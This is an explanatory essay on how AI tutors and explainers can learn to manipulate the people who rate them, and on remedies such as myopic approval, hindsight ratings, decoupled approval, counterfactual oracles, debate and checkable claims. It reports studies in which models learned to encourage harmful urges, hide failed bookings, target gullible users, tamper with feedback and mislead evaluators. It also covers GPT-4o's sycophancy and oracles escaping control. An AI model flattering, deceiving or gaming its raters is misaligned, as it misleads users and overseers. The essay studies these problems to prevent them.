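The experiment involved only two turns and a model from 2024, so it doesn't settle whether a more capable model would plan ahead anyway. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue schemes its training doesn't encourage, for instance because developers have given it a certain character.

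### Manipulation in a single turn

MONA doesn't address reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still use its second turn to write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering the inspector and teaching the false shortcut for fractions also take only one step.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately. If a tutor writes three pages in one step, it could win the pupil's trust and then exploit it within that step. A judge who approves each paragraph separately is more likely to notice something wrong, but she needs more time, and the tutor can still flatter the pupil in a single sentence.

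The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. It argued that the risks were still low enough for developers to look for reward hacking and correct it, and it presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. It made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare failures and don't trust their monitoring to catch them.

A simple version of myopic approval was already common by then. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of individual replies, each reply earns only its own rating. Chatbots trained this way can still become sycophantic, because one agreeable reply is enough to please the person rating it.

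## What happens when the learner gives the approval?

Suppose the fractions tutor has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every message, and developers train it on the buttons the pupil presses. This looks like a process reward because each message gets its own score and nobody measures what the pupil learned, and the training could even be myopic.

But the pupil presses the button after reading the message, which has already changed what she thinks about fractions, the tutor and herself. Her rating depends on that change:

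message → pupil's mind → rating → reward

A learner's rating reflects her beliefs after the explanation, so rewarding the AI for a high rating still rewards it for what she ends up believing, even though developers collect the rating within seconds. This can give the AI an incentive to control what she thinks. She is also badly placed to judge the maths, because a tutor that agrees with her wrong answer looks right to her.

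Developers have reasons to want these ratings anyway. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are free, that they could allow continuous training, and that satisfied users are good for business. Ratings can also show what suits a particular person. If the pizza picture helps one pupil and confuses another, their ratings may differ, but a score based only on the text would be the same for both.

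### Simulated users with thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. After training on these labels, the model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated. There were four settings:

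| What the user wants | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Support from a chatbot therapist for an urge, such as gambling or theft | 1 | To encourage the urge |
| A booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | 2 | To claim it worked, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
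| An opinion on a political issue | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model called her plan clever and told her she was only borrowing. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In two of the settings, each conversation lasted a single turn, so myopic training would have made no difference there.

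In that experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting sensible. A minority, whom they call "gameable", had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and still gave it high ratings for encouraging harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage such urges in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

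To see why a group this small is enough, suppose sensible users rate good advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while gameable users rate good advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 0.802 |

The third policy scores highest by only 0.012, but training can still find it because the difference is large within the gameable group. Someone who checked a hundred conversations at random would see about two bad ones.

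A profile that calls someone gullible makes the targeting look easy, so Williams and colleagues replaced the description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the two groups started with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users were gameable in these extra tests. A tutor could pick up similar cues, and might correct a confident pupil who answers 2/5 but congratulate an anxious one on the same answer.

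### Filters that changed the trick

The researchers tried two ways of preventing this. One was to mix ordinary safety training into each round, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

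The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones from training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained.

In the booking setting, the filter could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through. A user who is talked out of booking may never learn that the weather was an excuse, whereas one who is falsely told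 that the booking worked will eventually discover that she has no ticket.

This suggests that checking an AI tutor's explanations for correctness won't necessarily make learners' ratings safe to use as a reward. Learners still give higher ratings to whatever pleases them, and the check removes only the explanations that the judge recognises as wrong.

The simulated feedback was artificial. The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users liked. The booking tool failed every time, and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They didn't train on real people's ratings because of the cost and the ethical problems. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find and exploit bad ratings where they exist, but not how common such ratings are.

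They answer this objection by saying that a small minority of gameable users is enough. That is fair, but their gameable users rewarded encouragement reliably. Real people change their minds and press buttons carelessly, so 2% of real users might give a much weaker signal.

### The GPT-4o update

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also contributed to a real failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

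On 29 April, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). On 2 May, it gave a more specific account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

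This was an early assessment, and the update included other changes besides the reward based on thumbs ratings, such as how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI doesn't report what would have happened without the new reward, so the episode is weaker evidence about learner ratings than it might seem.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

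If a model learns to earn thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-up will probably make it look better. The testers' unease was more useful because it came from a source other than thumbs-up. The flattery was also widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

### How people rate agreement

Experiments with people can separate the effect of agreement from everything else in an update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from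 their own lives. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how the people who got the agreeable AI differed from those who got the critical one:

| Average rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
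| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Training compares thousands of replies, so even a 9% difference in rated quality can have a large effect if it is consistent.

Participants called the agreeable AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed the bias and allowed for it. The effects also held across personality types and attitudes to AI, unlike the 2% result, where the researchers had designed most of the simulated users to be immune.

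The critical AI isn't an ideal comparison, though. In the second experiment, it was told to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which people are likely to dislike. Participants might have rated a balanced reply as highly as the flattering one. That experiment also used ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

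### Feeling taught

A lesson can get good ratings without flattery. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the lecture version, an experienced instructor solved problems while the students filled in the answers. In the active version, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed the same solution. The slides and handouts were identical, and every student had one class of each kind, on different topics. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test.

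After the active class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A typical student would move from the 50th percentile to the 68th on the test, but drop to the 29th in how much she thought she had learned. An AI tutor rewarded with these ratings would have learned to lecture instead of teaching actively.

The likely reason is that a smooth explanation feels like understanding. Of 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students who thought the instructor was effective, which they mostly took to mean clear and well organised, felt that they had learned more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned,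 so learner ratings seem to be least reliable when they come from the people who most need teaching.

The students took the test immediately after class, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a month later. Other groups of students responded differently. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar but smaller gap. In active classrooms, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based ones. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more from the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, which the paper suggests may have made them better judges of their own learning.

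Perhaps teachers can also train students to rate lessons more accurately. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why struggling with a problem can help and why feelings of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt better about active learning. But a tutor rewarded for high ratings could raise them by giving the same talk before a lesson that was merely confusing.

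Ratings can also agree with one measure of learning and disagree with a later one. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus sat the same exams and then had to take more advanced courses that built on it, so the researchers could see how each calculus professor affected later results.

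They ranked the calculus professors separately by student ratings, effect on calculus marks and effect on marks in later courses. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus marks and −0.31 with the effect on later marks. The professor ranked last for effect on later marks came sixth in the ratings.

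These correlations concern small differences between professors, since one who was a standard deviation above average raised later marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it, which would please students and raise their marks without teaching them much they could use in later courses. If so, an AI tutor with both a good rating and a good immediate test score could still prepare its pupils badly for the next course.

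### Rating the consequences

If learners rate too early, one remedy is to let them see what happens first. Real consequences can take months, so Liang and colleagues simulate them in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, 2025). An AI gives advice, a simulation shows what might follow, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. The AI is then trained on this rating instead of an immediate one. Liang and colleagues tested the method on three consultancy tasks in simulation and also ran experiments with people. They report that people benefited significantly more from this AI's advice than from the advice of an AI trained on immediate feedback, and that satisfaction stayed high.

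Farquhar and colleagues' work on myopic training suggests the opposite. They want an approver to judge each step in advance, and when they used a simulated result as the approval instead, multi-step reward hacking came back.

Liang and colleagues want to stop an AI from earning a good rating by making the future sound better than it will be, while Farquhar and colleagues want to stop it from earning one through a plan that the approver wouldn't understand or want. An immediate thumbs-up is also a kind of approval in advance, but it comes from the person the message has just influenced, so it shows what can go wrong when the approver is easy to please.

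Invented scores for a fractions lesson show how each method can fail. The simulated homework is mostly fractions with a 1 on top.

| What the tutor does | Pupil's immediate rating | Pupil's rating after simulated homework | Teacher's approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains smoothly and praises her | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lets her try first and get stuck | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Teaches the false shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

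When the pupil rates the explanations immediately, she favors the smooth one. In hindsight she no longer does, because she can't do the homework, but she then favors the shortcut, which gets her most of the right answers. The teacher rejects the shortcut because she knows it is false, but she underestimates the value of letting the pupil struggle. Better homework would fix the pupil's hindsight ratings, but fixing the teacher's ratings would take a better teacher.

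Hindsight would probably help in one of the settings that Williams and colleagues used, but it could do harm in another. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket would give a low rating to the model that claimed to have booked one, so hindsight would probably remove that lie. In the setting about harmful choices, users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to push them towards those choices. If the simulation ends after a user's first pleasant cigarettes, before the harm appears, hindsight makes the advice worse.

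A longer simulation would include the illness, but it would also be harder to get right. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that *RLHS* may need more elaborate simulations in which events unfold in stages. A longer period also gives an explanation more time to change the person who rates it. For example, the man who came to love paperclips five years after seeing an advert would give the advert the highest rating in hindsight.

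After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the agreeable AI. A company that measures long-term satisfaction by how often people come back could therefore reward flattery again.

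To rate the explanation in hindsight, the inspector would need a simulation of the bridge in the hundred-year storm. She already can't follow the simulations behind the design, so she would have to trust this one too. If it uses the same wrong fatigue figure as the explanation, she will see the bridge survive and rate the explanation highly.

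## Does it help if someone other than the learner is the judge?

Developers can have someone other than the pupil, such as a teacher, score the text of the tutor's explanation. The pupil's comments, feelings and later test results then don't affect the reward, so the tutor gains nothing by charming her. A teacher is also much harder to convince that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5.

Keeping the learner from influencing the judge takes some care. The pupil's replies in the transcript can sway the teacher. Less obviously, in the bridge case, the inspector may share an office with the engineer who scores the explainer. If the explainer flatters the inspector, she may praise it to the engineer, who then gives it higher scores.

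### Sending one message and rating another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a training method that tolerates this kind of leak. Their *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) starts from a safe but slow method, in which a person rates each action before the system carries it out, so the action can't affect its own rating. **Decoupled approval** aims for the same result without the wait. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, the judge rates the other, and training reinforces only the rated one. A tutor trained this way would write two replies to the pupil's question, then send one to the pupil and the other to the teacher.

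Suppose the message the pupil receives shifts the teacher's next rating by some amount c. If the teacher rates message k, and her true approval of it is δ(k), the average training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here π(k) is the probability that the system writes k, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the network that makes k more likely. The second term splits into a product because the system drew the two messages independently. The last factor of that product is zero because the probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and on average these changes cancel. This leaves the update the system would have received without tampering.

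The proof needs c to be the same whichever message the teacher happens to rate.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
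| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is more or less accidental bumping, so decoupling removed about as much tampering as possible. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came with myopic approval, before any decoupling. The agents trained with myopic approval alone tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. The detector did badly because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

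The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the judge could recognize good play. Each result is also an average of only two runs.

### Where the extra marks go

To see how much depends on the equal shift, suppose the teacher's true approval is 0.8 for an honest explanation and 0.5 for flattery, and that delivering flattery adds 0.5 to the next rating. Let p be the share of delivered messages that are flattery.

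| Which ratings get the extra 0.5 | Average rating of honest text | Average rating of flattery | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoupling: the flattery just delivered | 0.8 | 1.0 | Flattery |
| Decoupled: any message rated after flattery | 0.8 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | Honesty |
| Decoupled: only flattery rated after flattery | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5p | Honesty if p is below 0.6, flattery if above |
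| Decoupled: any flattery the judge reads | 0.8 | 1.0 | Flattery |

In the second row, the pupil's good mood makes the teacher mark everything more leniently. Honest text stays 0.3 ahead however often the tutor flatters, as the proof implies.

In the third row, the happy pupil convinces the teacher that praise is good teaching, so the teacher raises the marks only for praise. A tutor that flatters half the time averages 0.75 for flattery, and training pushes it towards honesty. One that flatters 70% of the time averages 0.85, and training pushes it towards flattery. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work if the system rarely chooses these actions, which is consistent with the threshold in the example.

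The last row is the most serious for explanations. In the apple world, the agent had to push a block to change its feedback, and a judge could rate the idea of pushing the block without the block moving. But a judge has to read a message to rate it, and if reading it is enough to sway her, drawing the messages separately makes no difference. Decoupled approval can stop influence that reaches the judge through the pupil or the office, but not influence from the text she is rating.

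It also makes her job harder, because she has to imagine how a lesson would have gone after a reply the pupil never received.

### Rewarding only what nobody reads

Nobody can be swayed by an answer they haven't read. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) set out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is the system mentioned earlier that earns a reward only for predictions that stay hidden. In symbols,

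reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a score that is highest, on average, for an honest estimate, such as minus the squared error. The system does best by always answering as though nobody will read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise make 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. A system rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would make the profit exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its published answers stayed wrong because they were predictions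 of what the companies would make if nobody read them.

An unread explanation can't raise a pupil's test score, so developers would have to score it in some other way.

One possibility is to score the predictions in an explanation. The bridge explainer might predict how far the deck will sag under a given load, and a gauge could later measure the sag. That works for existing bridges, but somebody would have to build the new one whenever the answer stayed hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical treatment will work. The system learns to answer usefully only if people really test the treatment after a hidden answer. In the bridge example, the gauge also wouldn't measure whether the explanation was clear.

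An AI judge could read the whole text instead of a person. But the guarantee holds only if the scorer can't be manipulated, and models that mark explanations against rubrics have proved easy to fool. A simulated pupil could read the text and take a test, but that brings back the end-state reward and the false shortcut. The oracle therefore rewards an explainer for accurate predictions, but not for explaining them well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the system's own planning. People then don't have to discard real answers, but the variant doesn't provide a score for clarity.

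### Text that fools one reader and then another

If a person has to judge the explanation, it matters how well people can judge text from a system trained to please them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The evaluators had three minutes with the passage for each question, or ten minutes to test each program.

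The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong:

| Task | What training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings, based on users of a chatbot comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Predicted ratings, based on people judging similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
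| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. They learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Their programs also became harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set.

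Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain this. They earned twice as much for correct judgements about the passages as for wrong ones, and those who checked the trained model's programs took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The reward was at fault, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

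The most worrying detail for using a separate judge is that the evaluators who were fooled were not the people whose ratings shaped the reward. The models learned to convince one group, or a program standing in for that group, and their answers also convinced another. Having a teacher judge the explanations removes the tutor's reward for misleading the pupil. But if the tutor finds a way to mislead the teacher, the same text may well mislead the pupil too, even though the tutor isn't rewarded for that.

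The models had only about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. An engineer with a week to review a bridge design would surely catch more errors, but developers who need thousands of ratings can't allow that much time for each one.

### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

Another way to help a judge is **debate**, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and each tries to show the judge the flaws in the other's case. Debate is usually compared with **consultancy**, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. The inspector, who hears only from the bridge explainer, is one example.

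*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The AI systems had read a science-fiction story, and judges who hadn't read it chose between two answers to a question about it. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline.

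The researchers made the systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most likely to persuade a judge. This made AI judges less accurate when a consultant argued unopposed, but more accurate when two debaters argued against each other. In debates, the selection helped the side arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent.

This depended on a tool that marked quotations as genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without it, the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. A debate about the bridge would work best on points like the tenth wind test, where the opponent can name the test and the inspector can open the report. It would work less well on the hundred-year storm, because there is nothing to quote.

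Much of the gain may also come from giving the judge access to a hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, including maths, logic and science questions where nothing was hidden. On these questions, debate still beat consultancy, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. In a fairer version of consultancy, the consultant chose its own answer, and it convinced the judge as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

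Later work suggests that an opponent helps when it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checks its claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic either agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. Both conditions held in those three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge reported its objections as an opinion instead of checking them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one is plausible, and developers could check both conditions before training a tutor.

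### Training against a critic

All of those systems argued without learning from the result. A Google DeepMind team has since used debate to train a model, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The model both solved maths problems and criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

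Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up through many more training steps. Rewarding the solver for matching the true answers gave 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the critic's small gain of two percentage points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

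The critic can learn to fool the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will probably end in a fooled judge unless developers impose some such restriction. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic won with spurious complaints. A short limit leaves enough room for an objection about fractions, such as "try your rule on 2/3 + 1/4", but perhaps not for an objection to a fatigue calculation.

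The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a critic trained this way isn't rewarded for objecting to a misleading explanation of a correct answer. To train a tutor, developers would have to ask the judge to rule on the teaching, which nobody in these experiments tried.

### Judges who share the misconception

Debate is supposed to help a judge who starts out wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and topics few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant made no clear difference. An earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also recruited people with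 opposing beliefs and found a 6.9% gain from debate and a small loss from consultancy.

So people can recover from a misconception when someone argues against it. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and a reward based on such verdicts would be wrong about two times in five. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but by their own statistical test this rise could be chance. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though its decline could be chance.

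More judges help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three engineers each have a 70% chance of being right about the bridge. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three learned the same wrong fatigue figure from the same handbook, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is no better than one engineer. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one, but the opposite was true in diverse panels.

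An opposing debater helps in the handbook case only if it can recognize that the figure is wrong. The debaters in these experiments were usually copies of one model, and if both copies have learned the wrong figure, neither will challenge it.

### Judges who know too much

A judge who knows far more than the learner can miss problems of a different kind. A maths teacher reads "make the denominators match" and supplies the missing step without noticing, because to her it means turning 1/2 into 3/6. She doesn't picture a pupil who changes only the denominator and writes 1/6 + 1/6. Psychologists call this difficulty in imagining not knowing something you know the curse of knowledge. A tutor rewarded by such a judge has no reason to spell the step out, and may lose marks for being long-winded.

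Wen and colleagues used only experienced readers and programmers, and they note that less or more capable evaluators might give different results. For teaching, the two groups would probably fail in opposite directions. Here are invented scores from the maths teacher and from a pupil in another class who hasn't learned fractions yet:

| Lesson | Teacher | Other pupil | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
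| False shortcut, clearly explained | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| True but skips a step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| True, with every step written out | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

When the teacher is the only judge, the lesson that skips a step wins, and when the other pupil is the only judge, the shortcut wins. Multiplying their scores selects the good lesson, because a lesson then has to satisfy both.

However, the second pupil's score depends on how the lesson affected her mind, so the tutor now has a control incentive over her instead of over the first pupil. The teacher's score limits the damage only where the teacher can recognise a falsehood, as she can with fractions. In the bridge case, a newcomer could report which pages confused him, but the senior engineer who is meant to mark down false claims doesn't know which claims are false.

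A teacher could instead learn what pupils misread by marking homework from other people's classes, which the tutor can't affect. This requires records of past mistakes, which schools have for fractions but nobody has for a new kind of bridge.

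## Can explanations be limited to claims that can be checked?

A judge who reads a tutor's message may not notice which sentence will mislead the pupil. Developers could instead restrict the form of explanations so that the tutor can't write such sentences. Ideally, an explanation would contain only **checkable claims**, statements that the learner or a third party can test without trusting the explainer. Tighter restrictions block more manipulation but also rule out more good teaching.

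### From a fixed list to free text

The tightest restriction is to make the AI pick its answer from a list that people have approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the system is arbitrarily intelligent and would send any message that could free it from human control. Even such a system is safe if the list contains no such message. To allow a wider range of answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

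A fractions tutor of this kind might choose among eight lessons that teachers have written. It couldn't teach the false shortcut or flatter the pupil, but it also couldn't help a pupil who turns 1/2 + 1/3 into 1/6 + 1/6 unless a teacher had anticipated that mistake. The inspector's list might be "approve", "reject" and "test further". An AI limited to these answers couldn't charm her, but it also couldn't explain its choice, so she would have to take it on trust.

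Answers that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. Ten choices among eight lessons allow more than a billion sequences, and no teacher has reviewed them all. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to reward an oracle for each answer separately, as in myopic training. If people use several oracles, they should settle the reward for one before they consult the next.

Even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the AI names the weakest part of the bridge and earns a reward if engineers find a fault there. If it says "cables", the engineers spend a month examining the cables and probably find something. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a related problem, in which an oracle picks a research project to fund and nobody knows how the others would have done. They suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between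 the two results. Similarly, the engineers could also spend a month examining a randomly chosen part of the bridge.

A slightly looser format is the machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies that every step follows from stated assumptions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses oracles that only do mathematics, and warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate people. With a sound checker, a confident tone makes no difference, and the tutor can't prove that the shortcut works for all fractions. But a formal proof that 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 would baffle most ten-year-olds. The inspector could get a proof that the cables will hold if the steel has a certain strength and the load stays below a set limit. The proof wouldn't show that the steel is that strong, so the checker wouldn't catch a wrong fatigue figure.

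*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes "self-proving" models. A fixed program checks each of their answers at the time of use. The protection against false answers has to hold for any model, including a deceptive one. But a model isn't guaranteed to be able to prove its true answers. Researchers measure only how often it does so on average, and when it can't, the learner gets no explanation.

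Developers could also allow explanations built from sourced quotations. The explainer then couldn't invent a wind test, because the inspector could open the report. But it could still mislead the inspector by quoting "the deck held" from a sentence that continues "until the wind reached 90 kilometres an hour". A tutor limited to quoting a textbook couldn't respond to a pupil's own mistake, and an explainer couldn't quote the most important facts about a new kind of bridge, because nobody has written them down yet.

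Numbered claims, each with a test, leave more room for original explanations. The inspector might read that the deck sags 40 centimetres under a full load, followed by a calculation she can rerun. This format excludes claims that nobody can test yet, such as how the bridge will behave in a hundred-year storm, as well as an experienced engineer's feeling that a joint looks wrong. The result also depends on who chooses the test. The tutor could claim that its shortcut always works and suggest trying 1/4 + 1/5, where it does work, but a pupil who picks her own fractions will probably soon find a sum where it fails.

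The loosest restriction is to allow free text but delete praise, urgency, anecdotes and similar devices. The explainer could no longer tell the inspector that an engineer of her calibre will see the design is sound. It could still give almost any explanation of the bridge, but the pupil who thinks she is bad at maths would lose the encouragement she needs. The explainer could also still choose which facts to include and how many.

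### A weak checker and a strong writer

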